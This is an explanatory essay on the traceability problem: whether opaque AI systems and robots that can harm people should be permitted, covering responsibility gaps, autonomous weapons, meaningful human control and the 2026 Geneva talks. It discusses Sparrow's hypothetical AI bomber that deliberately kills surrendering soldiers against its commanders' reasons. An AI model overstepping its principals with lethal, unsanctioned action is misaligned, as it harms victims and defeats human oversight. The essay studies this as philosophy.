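# Should AI systems and robots that can harm people be permitted when the causes of their behaviour cannot be traced?

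## What it means to trace a machine's behaviour, and why permission might depend on it

The traceability problem is the difficulty of finding what caused a machine's harmful behaviour and who is responsible for it. Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers care about it because it bears on whether people should be allowed to build, test, sell or use a machine that can harm others when nobody, including its makers, can explain why it acts as it does. Some hold that such a machine should not be used, or even exist, while it threatens human interests. Others hold that testing, physical limits, monitoring and a duty to compensate victims can make the risk acceptable without a full explanation. Both camps use the word "trace" in several senses, which an invented accident helps to distinguish.

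A warehouse uses wheeled robots to carry shelving. Each robot has a camera and a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from written rules. The network sorts what is ahead into categories such as "person", "shelf" and "loose packaging". One robot turns into an aisle where a worker is crouching over a dropped box, hits her without slowing down, and breaks her ankle.

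The investigators start with the log. It shows that the camera first captured her at four metres and the network labelled the image "loose packaging". The steering software allowed the robot to push through packaging at its normal 1.5 metres a second, and the bumper cut the motor on contact, a little under three seconds after the first image. Tracing the events means establishing from records what the machine sensed, what it did and when, and in this case the investigators can do so completely.

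Tracing the mechanism means establishing which part of a machine's design, training or internal workings produced its behaviour. Here the investigators fail to establish why the network labelled a crouching woman as packaging. They feed the recorded image back in and get the same label, which confirms the log but doesn't explain the label. Somebody suspects that her silver jacket was the cause, so they photograph ten colleagues crouching in silver jackets. The network mislabels three of them, in no pattern that anyone can see.

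Tracing the responsible person means establishing which human or organisation must answer for the machine's behaviour. The worker wants to know who must answer for her injured ankle, but the manufacturer, the installer and the warehouse manager can each blame the other two. The manufacturer trained the network on the best images it could get. The installer switched on the setting that lets robots push through packaging, because the customer had complained about stoppages. The warehouse manager had moved the picking lane the week before.

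Changing the details of the case changes what can be traced. If the manufacturer had signed a contract accepting liability for every injury, investigators could hold it responsible, at least in law, without knowing the mechanism behind the machine's behaviour. Suppose instead they discovered that a labelling firm had marked photographs of people under tarpaulins as packaging, but the firm had since dissolved and everyone else had made reasonable checks. They would then know the mechanism but have nobody to hold responsible. They might also find the fault without a log, if the log had overwritten itself but an inspection revealed a cracked lens.

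Finding the person responsible for a harm was difficult even before machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) calls this the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to determine who was responsible for what. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The safety researchers Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found many causes, including software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports, but concluded that it was hard to blame a single person. The machine ran on conventional code that people could read, so being able to trace the causes of a harm does not guarantee that we can identify who is to blame.

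The phrase "traceability problem" has no single meaning in the literature. The broadest well-known definition comes from Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, who in 2016 sorted the ethical concerns that algorithms raise into six types. Five are about the evidence an algorithm relies on and the effects it has. The sixth, traceability, can arise from any of the other five. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, which follows this classification, describes the problem as the difficulty of detecting harms, finding their cause and assigning blame when AI systems behave in unexpected ways. On this definition, tracing is complete only when someone has found both the cause and the party responsible.

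European policy documents often use "traceability" in a narrower sense. In *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, treats it chiefly as a matter of documentation. The group asks developers to record the data sets, how they gathered and labelled the data, the algorithms and the system's decisions, so that someone can later work out why a decision was wrong. The warehouse in the example could keep perfect records of this kind and still have a traceability problem in Mittelstadt and colleagues' sense if its investigators could not explain the label "loose packaging".

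### Programs that nobody understands

The worry first arose about programs that people had written. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the German-American computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued, according to Wikipedia's article on the book, that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers will always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom. He also objected that large AI programs are "incomprehensible", according to a University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn't do*. The slide includes a later example: a person may know how the chess computer Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov.

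A system is usually called opaque when people cannot follow its inner workings even if they can inspect them. Opacity is different from secrecy, though the two often occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes American judges who relied on risk scores without fully understanding how the probabilities were calculated, in part because the algorithm was proprietary. Publishing the algorithm would have ended the secrecy, but the judges might still not have been able to follow the calculation.

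In a passage that *Judging Computation* reproduces, Weizenbaum granted that computers might reach "correct" decisions in some cases, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought the issue was ethical and that engineering could not settle it, so better performance would not have changed his mind.

Three years later, the philosopher James Moor took nearly the opposite view. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), he treated a computer's competence as an empirical question, to be answered mainly from its performance. He named two kinds of evidence, the computer's record of decisions and the justifications given for them. How much each counts depends on the standards for judging the decisions. When every decision is plainly correct or incorrect, as in betting on a horse race, a long record of winners is enough, and it hardly matters if the bettor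 cannot explain his picks. When the standards are fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays, there is no clear record of right and wrong decisions, so an observer has to look at the reasons.

Moor thought a machine could meet even the more demanding test. His example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. It worked from more than 200 explicit rules and could display the ones behind a recommendation, so a physician could check its advice without knowing its overall record. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its advice acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor held that looking inside the machine was "not essential, at least not in principle", because we can infer competence from good enough performance, much as we do with other people. He conceded that inspection is useful in practice, because a program that generally does well can still contain undetected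 bugs.

MYCIN is a slightly awkward example for that last claim, because people could read its rules, so its users were not relying on an opaque system as users of a neural network are. The horse-race argument is the part of Moor's case that carries over to opaque systems, but only where people can agree on what counts as a correct decision.

Moor concluded that computers, even those with a good record, should never choose human values and goals. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone can keep to this limit, because values are intertwined with computer decision making from the start. She might have in mind a case like that of the warehouse robot, where the setting that lets it push through packaging already accepts some risk to people in return for fewer stoppages.

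### Why learned systems are harder to trace

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes how programmers gradually lose control over machines as programming methods develop. In a conventional program, the programmer writes each statement, anyone can inspect the code, and every error is someone's mistake, which a person can find, isolate and fix. With an expert system such as MYCIN, the programmer gives up some control over the order in which steps run, but people can still read and correct its facts and rules.

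A neural network has no such list of rules. A single artificial neuron with three inputs multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and applies a function to the sum, so its output is f(w₁i₁ + w₂i₂ + w₃i₃). Training changes the weights little by little to shrink the difference between the network's output and the desired one. What the network learns is spread across all the weights. Matthias concluded that people can neither look at the information stored in the network nor see what information is missing. They can only apply test inputs and observe the outputs, as the investigators did with their ten silver jackets.

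Some systems also keep learning while in use. Matthias described a 90-storey tower with sixteen elevators whose controller adapts to traffic by trial and error. If there is a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the controller should learn to leave idle cars there, and to stop doing so afterwards. The designer has to permit some mistakes for the controller to learn this way. Those mistakes are also harder to trace, because the weights that produced them may have changed by the time someone investigates. Many networks now in service keep their weights fixed between updates, so an investigator can at least replay the event, although the replay does not explain why it happened.

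Matthias's moral argument starts from the principle that a person is rightly held responsible only for what she can control. Normally a manufacturer passes control to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible, and otherwise the operator is. With a learning machine, neither can predict the specific behaviour, so the machine can cause harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. This situation is known as the responsibility gap. Matthias wrote that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

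Matthias called the first option unrealistic because, he argued, simple, verifiable programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and automated medical diagnosis, and most citizens would not accept leaving those tasks undone. He gave no evidence about what citizens would accept. His examples also suggest that there is more than one kind of control. In one, the designers of a program for diagnosing lung cancer had deliberately made it more likely to raise false alarms and less likely to miss cancers. They could not foresee a particular mistake, but they had considerable influence over which kind of mistake would be common. Matthias took this to show that the programmer had done his best and that society as a whole had accepted the remaining risk. It could equally show that the designers bear some responsibility for the program's mistakes.

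Suppose the adaptive controller in the elevator example strands an executive for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. In a footnote, Matthias denied that the manufacturer is responsible for that particular behaviour, but allowed that it might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warning of the dangers. Permission for the warehouse robot can similarly be divided into permission to build it in a laboratory, to test it on an empty floor, to sell it and to run it among people who are crouching over boxes. Each activity exposes different people to different risks. An objection that rules out running the robot among people may not apply to building it, unless building it endangers someone.

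### The argument for withholding permission

Set out in premises, the case against permission runs as follows.

1. People should permit a machine that can seriously harm others only if, when it does harm, someone can establish what produced the behaviour and who must answer for it.
2. For some machines, nobody can establish one or both of these things.
3. Therefore people should withhold permission from those machines for as long as they can seriously harm others.

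Premise 2 is a factual claim that may be false, or become false, for a given machine. Interpretability research tries to make it false by explaining a trained model's behaviour from its internal computations. Premise 1 is the moral claim. Its defenders have offered at least six reasons for it, which do not all require the same kind of tracing.

Responsibility is the reason philosophers have discussed most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions that most accounts of responsibility share: the person had a causal connection to the outcome, could know and consider the possible consequences, and was free to act otherwise. If nobody involved with a machine meets these conditions, either someone is blamed who does not deserve it or nobody is blamed. Robert Sparrow argues against autonomous weapons on these grounds. His argument requires tracing the responsible person, and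 explaining the machine's mechanism matters only as far as it helps to find that person.

A second reason to require tracing is to correct faults. Engineers who do not know why the robot hit the worker cannot be sure that they have stopped it from hitting another. After retraining, the network may label the three jackets correctly but still have the same weakness with some other garment. The Therac-25 injured more patients after the first overdose, partly because the early reports were not investigated adequately. Engineers therefore need to trace the mechanism, even if an insurer has paid every victim and a chief executive has accepted all the blame.

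Henry Thompson, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, made an early argument about predicting machines' behaviour in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (1985). He observed that society lets doctors, judges and pilots act on others only after training and evaluation, and asked what the equivalent would be for a machine. He thought there was none for special-purpose systems more complicated than a thermostat. His reason was that a simulated test sorts situations into the same categories as the machine's specification, so it cannot reveal that the specification left out something relevant. In 1960, for example, an American missile-warning system raised an alert because of radar echoes off the rising moon. Thompson counted this as the machine meeting its specification but still performing incorrectly. The objection doesn't apply to a thermostat because temperature is almost always the only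 thing that matters to its job.

People affected by a decision, such as someone refused a loan or parole, may also be entitled to know the reasons for it, even if it was right. Weizenbaum's remark about unacceptable bases and Moor's concession that justifications matter more where standards are fuzzy both apply here. An engineer's account of the weights would not be enough, since those affected need an explanation they can understand and contest.

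Victims also need redress. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry lists determining who is liable to punishment or compensation as one purpose of assigning responsibility in computing. An injured worker who has to prove what went wrong inside a neural network may never be paid. But how much this reason matters depends on the law, because under strict liability she can be compensated without proving that anyone was at fault.

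The remaining reason is that tracing the cause of a catastrophe afterwards comes too late to be of use. Thompson measured risk by weighting the probability of each failure by its severity and adding up the results. On that measure, he judged automatic control of a power grid probably worth having, because a failure would be very inconvenient but would probably kill few people. He judged a system that launches nuclear missiles on warning of an attack intolerable, because its failure would do enormous harm and nobody can test it realistically beforehand. Nobody understands the mechanism of such a system well enough to make up for the lack of realistic trials. Thompson called the tolerable level of risk a moral and political decision, which is in some tension with his flat statement that no such special-purpose system should ever act autonomously.

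### The general counterargument

The opposing argument has the same form.

1. People may permit a machine that can seriously harm others if the remaining risk is acceptable, given the benefits and the alternatives, and if those it harms have a remedy.
2. For some machines, testing, containment, monitoring and liability can meet both conditions although nobody can fully trace the machine's behaviour.
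3. Therefore people may permit some machines whose behaviour nobody can fully trace.

Containment means limiting what a fault can do, whatever its cause. The conclusion is that permission does not require full tracing, though tracing can still be useful. This applies only to machines for which someone has met the two conditions, so a defender could accept it for warehouse robots and reject it for missile launchers.

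Much of the support for premise 2 comes from outcome evidence, which shows how often a system does harm or good in trials or use but not why. Moor's winning bettor is a pure example. Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots has run for n hours without an injury, and the chance of an injury in any hour is p, independent of every other hour. The probability of a record with no injuries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n, so 30,000 hours without an injury support the claim, at 95% confidence, that injuries happen no more than about once in 10,000 hours. This calculation requires no knowledge of the network, but it assumes that future hours will resemble past ones. That assumption no longer holds if the robots keep learning or a manager moves the picking lane.

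Such evidence can be used in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the robots, the main claim might be that they can safely carry shelving among trained staff in one building. It would rest on narrower claims that the motors cannot reach a speed at which a collision breaks bones, that a separate scanner stops the wheels for any obstacle, however the network labels it, and that a supervisor can halt the fleet after a near miss. Crash tests, inspection reports and the record of hours of operation without incident would support those claims. The case could also include an explanation of the network, but it may be adequate without one. If the owner moves the robots to a hospital corridor, somebody has to make the argument again for that setting.

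Matthias had already considered statistics of this kind and set them aside. Even if we knew that 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance, he argued, that would not guarantee against errors, so it would not usefully answer the question of responsibility. A defender of the counterargument can accept this and still think the figure is what a regulator needs, because the regulator is asking how much harm to expect.

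## Autonomous weapons and the demand that someone be responsible

Weapons exist to harm people, so a regulator cannot judge them only by how much harm to expect. Under the laws of war, it also matters whether the people harmed were legitimate targets, and if they were not, someone usually has to be held responsible. This is harder with an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Investigators might recover complete records of a wrongful attack and still find nobody they could fairly blame.

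Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that this makes it wrong to send sufficiently autonomous weapons to war. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject his argument but say that variants of it have been central to the moral case for a ban.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI attacks deliberately and with full knowledge of the situation, not because a sensor failed or someone confused the orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asked whom prosecutors should charge when there is no pilot.

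His answer depends on the premise that people can fight justly only if someone can be morally and legally responsible for the deaths they cause, especially those of civilians. He thought this was the least respect that soldiers owe their enemies, and that killing without it treats them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. Sparrow also argued on practical grounds that the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians falls on whoever decides to attack, so it cannot apply if nobody decides. And if courts could not identify war criminals, they could not prosecute them, which would make wars worse.

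Sparrow thought it fair to blame the programmer for the aircraft's unintended behaviour only if the programmer had been negligent. The manufacturer may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and the army then accepted that risk by using it. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compared blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

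Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells may land off target and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow thought the comparison might be close enough for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but he rejected it for one that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence that choice without determining it. The risk of punishing officers for decisions they did not control grows as weapons become more autonomous.

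The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argued that we can hold something responsible only if we can make sense of punishing it, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could destroy the aircraft, but this would count as punishment only if the machine's suffering moved us as a person's does, and if we would feel we had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. A machine that met this condition would be a moral person, so sending it to die in place of a human soldier would still be sending a person to die.

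Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons is unfair to somebody whatever the army does. If it blames nobody, it wrongs the victims, and if it blames the commanding officer, it may punish her for something she could not control.

Sparrow accepted that accidents happen in any war and that sometimes nobody can justly be blamed for them. He objected to weapons that by their nature typically lead to this result, and he included anti-personnel mines among them because nobody who lays a mine decides whom it will kill. Mines are among the easiest weapons to explain, so a weapon can fail to meet Sparrow's demand even when its makers fully understand how it works.

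### What kind of autonomy removes responsibility

Sparrow's bomber has something like beliefs, desires and values, and it revises them, which makes it much more advanced than the weapons diplomats are now trying to regulate. He thought the cruise missiles and torpedoes of his day, which could find their way to a target or to some extent choose one, raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Diplomats define autonomous weapons by what they do, and some weapons that fit the definition do not use AI at all.

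If a drone's neural network mistakes a tractor for a tank and nobody can establish why, the officer who launched it seems, on Sparrow's account, to be in the same position as one whose artillery shell lands off target. She accepted a risk of error when she gave the order, and she can answer for it. If so, the network's opacity alone does not create a responsibility gap. On Matthias's account, the inability to predict specific behaviour is enough to remove control. That would create a gap in the drone case, but it also seems to excuse the artillery officer.

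Gunners know roughly how far their shells scatter, so an officer can decide whether a village is too close to the target. She may have no comparable figure for the drone's network, or only one from a desert test range when she is about to fight in farmland. Without a figure for the conditions she will fight in, she cannot judge the risk she is accepting, and the comparison with artillery fails. Testing in those conditions could supply the figure without anyone explaining the network.

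For the bomber, Sparrow needs the stronger claim that a machine can make its own decision and still not be the kind of thing that can be held responsible for it. Critics have doubted that both can be true. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the journal that published Sparrow's paper, argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle and that the arguments against them rest on an incoherent assumption. There is a tension in treating the machine as enough of an agent to excuse its commander but not enough of one to be blamed.

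Sparrow used the child soldier to show that an agent can act outside its commander's full control without being responsible for what it does. A child can make a wide range of decisions, so a commander does not control everything the child does. But the child cannot understand the full moral significance of killing and cannot appropriately be punished. This problem remains even when the child is reliable. Sparrow remarked that sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height. He saw an uneasy region between tools, whose users are responsible for them, and adults, who are responsible for themselves. He expected robots to enter that region and stay there for the foreseeable future.

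Simpson and Müller agree that the region exists. Their example is the murder of the British toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-olds in 1993. They argue that nobody was fully responsible for his death if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But they think child soldiers are a different case. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is responsible for the killings those children carried out, and so are his adult lieutenants. Handing a dangerous tool to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, like giving a learner the keys to a car and letting her drive off alone. Simpson and Müller argue that a robot's partial competence, like the learner's, excuses nobody.

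This reply succeeds against Sparrow's example, because anyone who arms a child knows that the child is unfit for the task. It is less convincing for a weapon that has passed every reasonable test and then bombs a surrendering column. The commander had good grounds to think the weapon was fit for the task, so he or she was not negligent. Simpson and Müller accept that some wrongful killings by robots would be nobody's fault, but argue that using the robots could still be permissible.

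Another way to close the gap is for someone senior enough to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, as a minister might for a fleet of drones. Victims' relatives could then hold the minister to account, and she would have a motive for caution. But she would have no more control over a particular attack than the commander had. Sparrow's worry about punishing people for what they could not control would therefore apply to her too, although less strongly because she volunteered.

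Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman argue in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017) that any responsibility gap would arise because people decided to deploy machines without knowing how they would behave and without practices that assign responsibility for the results, not because the technology is complex. People choose the learning algorithm, decide that it is reliable enough for the task, and release it. Johnson and Noorman therefore want developers to settle early in the design who is responsible for what, for example by building in recorders that help to establish who was accountable for a failure. They also warn against vague claims of autonomy, since a drone that can land itself on an aircraft carrier is autonomous in a sense that has little to do with choosing whom to attack.

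Johnson and Noorman are right that nothing forces an army to deploy a weapon for which nobody can answer. However, this doesn't show that Sparrow was wrong to oppose deploying one. It arguably makes his conclusion more practical, because people can decide not to deploy the weapon. Johnson and Noorman also show that responsibility can extend beyond Sparrow's programmer and commander to others, including the officials who buy a weapon and the engineers who certify it. Each of them can answer for their own decision, but Sparrow would deny that this amounts to answering for the death of a particular prisoner.

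### Whether fair risk is enough

Simpson and Müller think that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that armies do not need someone to blame for every death. They adapt the idea of a tolerance level from engineering, where it means the degree of reliability a system ought to achieve. Setting this level means weighing the cost of making the system more reliable against its value, the harm it would do if it failed, and who would suffer that harm.

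They illustrate this with a bridge. An engineer who puts too much sand in the concrete is to blame if the bridge collapses. So is a driver who takes a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit. But a once-in-300-years flood might bring down a bridge that was built and used properly. If a stronger bridge would have been a waste of resources, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Simpson and Müller describe such deaths as outside the tolerance level, because the bridge was not required to withstand the conditions that caused them.

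On this view, most wrongful killings by robots would still be somebody's fault. Engineers are to blame if they build a weapon below the required standard, commanders if they use it outside the specified conditions, and governments if they fail to regulate it. But the standard might permit a weapon that attacks, for example, one civilian for every hundred combatants, and nobody would be to blame for civilian deaths within that limit. Somebody might still owe compensation, just as the maker of an antimalarial drug may owe it to the few patients who hallucinate, even though selling the drug was justified.

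An obvious objection to comparing weapons with bridges and drugs is that people who cross a bridge benefit from it and accept the risk, while civilians in an enemy country have not agreed to face armed robots. The army that sends the robots seems to be protecting its own soldiers by shifting the danger to those civilians. Simpson and Müller respond by extending an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death and a government can choose among several policies.

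| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F prevents more deaths than policy E, but it does so by making a million people five times as likely to die as before. Nobody can justify that to those people by pointing out that others are safer. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves everyone better off than no action would. Simpson and Müller think a government should choose H over G when it can. They argue that using killer robots can resemble G when H is unavailable. One side's soldiers would escape the risk entirely, and the other side's civilians would still face some risk,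 but less than human soldiers would have posed.

This yields two conditions. An army may use robots only if a force that includes them exposes civilians to a lower risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and the risk from the force with robots must also be as low as is technologically feasible. Both conditions are about outcomes, so in principle an army could meet them with a weapon whose mechanism nobody can explain. Simpson and Müller, whose slogan is "Regulate; don't ban," would have governments license weapons only after thorough testing.

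Either figure would be hard to establish. Nobody can run a controlled trial of a war, and enemies would soon find camouflage or tactics that confuse the robots, as Simpson and Müller acknowledge. They report that researchers disagree about which figure would be lower. The roboticist Ronald Arkin favours the robots, and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey favours human soldiers. Their most convincing examples are places with few civilians to hit, such as the air, the sea floor, space and nearly uninhabited land. They also suggest patrols that attack only armoured vehicles and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures.

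The comparison also assumes that robots do not change how often armies fight. If robots halved the risk to civilians in each operation, but a government that no longer feared for its own soldiers launched three times as many operations, civilians would face one and a half times the original risk. Simpson and Müller concede that the technology might make governments too likely to go to war, and they present their conditions as necessary for just use, without claiming they are sufficient.

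Even if robots made people less likely to be killed, Sparrow could reply that a lower risk is no substitute for respect, which he later made the subject of *Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016). Simpson and Müller answer that what counts as disrespectful partly depends on convention, and that people will get used to armed robots as they got used to artillery and even to self-checkout machines. This seems weaker than the rest of their case, since people can also get used to treatment that wrongs them. Their argument about risk is strong against the practical grounds for Sparrow's premise, because a regulator who enforces a tolerance level can do some of what a war-crimes court would do, but it does little to weaken his claim about what each victim is owed.

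### Meaningful human control

Requiring a person to approve every strike would be a simpler way to keep someone responsible. Sparrow agreed that this would avoid the problem for a while, but he doubted that armies would keep to it. Air combat may become too fast for human decisions, and enemies can jam the link between a weapon and its operator. Once one country stops using operators, its rivals have a strong incentive to do the same. A person who approves strikes may also depend on information that she cannot check. Sparrow's example was a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible, even though she made the final decision.

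Campaigners and diplomats therefore began to demand that human control be "meaningful". The campaign group Article 36 stated the principle that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so be morally responsible for them. The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular although nobody had a detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

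According to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot go outside to help someone may recognise the reasons for going, but his phobia keeps him from acting on them. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but through a process that belongs to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied both requirements to processes that include machines, and called the resulting conditions tracking and tracing.

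Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander does not want to attack a building with children inside. The system must correctly detect whether children are inside and hold or release its attack accordingly. It must also be a system that would have behaved properly in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A good record is therefore not enough for tracking if the system achieved it by relying on the wrong thing.

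An opaque or probabilistic system can meet the condition if it responds reliably enough. Testers could have discovered the program's fault without looking inside it, by showing it a husky in the snow, but only if they had thought to try snow. A battlefield can differ from the test range in far more ways than anyone can list, and testers who knew what the network relies on would know which differences to try. Tracking does not logically require an explanation of the mechanism, but without one it is hard to be confident that a weapon meets the condition.

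For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing mainly concerns what people understand before anything goes wrong. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame her for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where we trace responsibility for a crash back to when the driver, still sober, chose to drink.

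It matters that one person meets both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses well but assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders know that this decision is theirs, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends misuse, and together they have all the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say there is still a responsibility gap, because no single person has both. They doubted that commanders of the time could close it. A general would have to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon was, whether civilians might be nearby, whether an enemy could take over its software and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

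Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the framework deliberately leaves open whether this person needs expert knowledge of the system's inner logic or only knowledge of how it typically behaves. Santoni de Sio has since written that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. On that view, a commander could be in control of an opaque weapon if she knew its limits well enough.

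Kozlovski also discusses a case that suggests a limit to this. A manager rejects a job applicant on the advice of an opaque system. He has good reason to think the system is unbiased, but it is in fact biased. He can say why he followed the advice but not why the system gave it, so he cannot explain the rejection. Armies already use systems such as Lavender and Maven to recommend targets, and an officer who approves a recommendation may be in the same position. She could tell a dead man's relatives why she trusted the system, but she might not be able to tell them why it selected him. Sparrow thought that relatives were entitled to know the reasons for a death.

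Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that the robots of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if they started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment. They left open that future weapons might meet this standard with better training, suitable institutions and use limited to the right kinds of operation. They also stressed that control does not make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because she is fully in control of it.

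Sparrow's bomber would fail the tracking condition because it acted against any reason a decent commander would have had. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore agree with Sparrow about that machine, but they turn the demand for a responsible person into a standard that some autonomous weapons might meet.

Kozlovski objects that the standard assumes the relevant reasons point to one action, which is often false. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they are not exactly equal either, since a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would not settle the choice. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. It could arise for a weapon that can either destroy an ammunition truck now, at a small risk to a farmhouse, or wait until the truck has passed the farmhouse and risk losing the truck. The commander's reasons may forbid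 firing while a family stands in the yard and require firing on an empty road, but leave the cases in between undecided, so a system that is supposed to follow her reasons has no definite guidance in those cases.

Kozlovski thinks several proposals for making tracking workable do not solve this problem. Designers could restrict the system to good reasons or set moral boundaries on its operation in advance, but the remaining reasons may still not settle the choice. They could give each reason a numerical score, but this assumes that a single scale can measure all of them. Kozlovski also argues that underdetermination makes tracing harder to achieve.

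The objection probably doesn't defeat the framework. Its defenders could require only that a system never do what the relevant reasons rule out, which would be enough to condemn the bombing of surrendering soldiers. Somebody would still have to decide the cases those reasons leave open, either on the spot or by a rule set beforehand. Kozlovski cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that when reasons don't settle a choice, a person can give herself most reason to choose an option by committing to it. If she is right, a machine that picks for the commander makes a decision that should have been the commander's. Such decisions may be common in war, because the law forbids attacks that do disproportionate harm to civilians, and there is no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against military advantage.

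### The negotiations in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In November 2026 they met in Geneva for the review conference they hold every five years, and had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules.

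The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was among those asking for such rules. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the third day of the conference, urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. According to Anews, a Turkish news site, the ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and that restricts all others. The ICRC's 2021 position described unpredictable weapons as those designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

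The description requires that a weapon's effects be both predictable and explainable, and a weapon may meet one demand without meeting the other. Officers can predict the effects if they know from tests how often the weapon errs in the conditions where they mean to use it. Explaining the effects might mean only saying how the weapon generally responds to its surroundings, or it might mean saying why it hit a particular farmhouse, which for a neural network would often require tracing the mechanism. The stricter reading could prohibit many weapons that recognise targets with neural networks, however good their record, while the looser one would prohibit only those that nobody had tested adequately. On either reading, the word "sufficiently" leaves the threshold open. Because the description mentions use as well as design, the same weapon might be lawful in the open sea and prohibited in a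 town.

Neither prohibition directly requires that a person be responsible, although a commander is easier to hold to account if she could predict what her weapon would do. The ban on targeting people would apply even to a weapon that was fully predictable and explained. Other participants put more emphasis on responsibility and control. Anews reports that the UN human rights office raised concerns about accountability before the conference, and that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

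A group of government experts had already agreed on "elements for an instrument" that states could work from, but not on whether the instrument should be legally binding. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked the conference to allow one year to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

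The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement. It gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, though Nakamitsu acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

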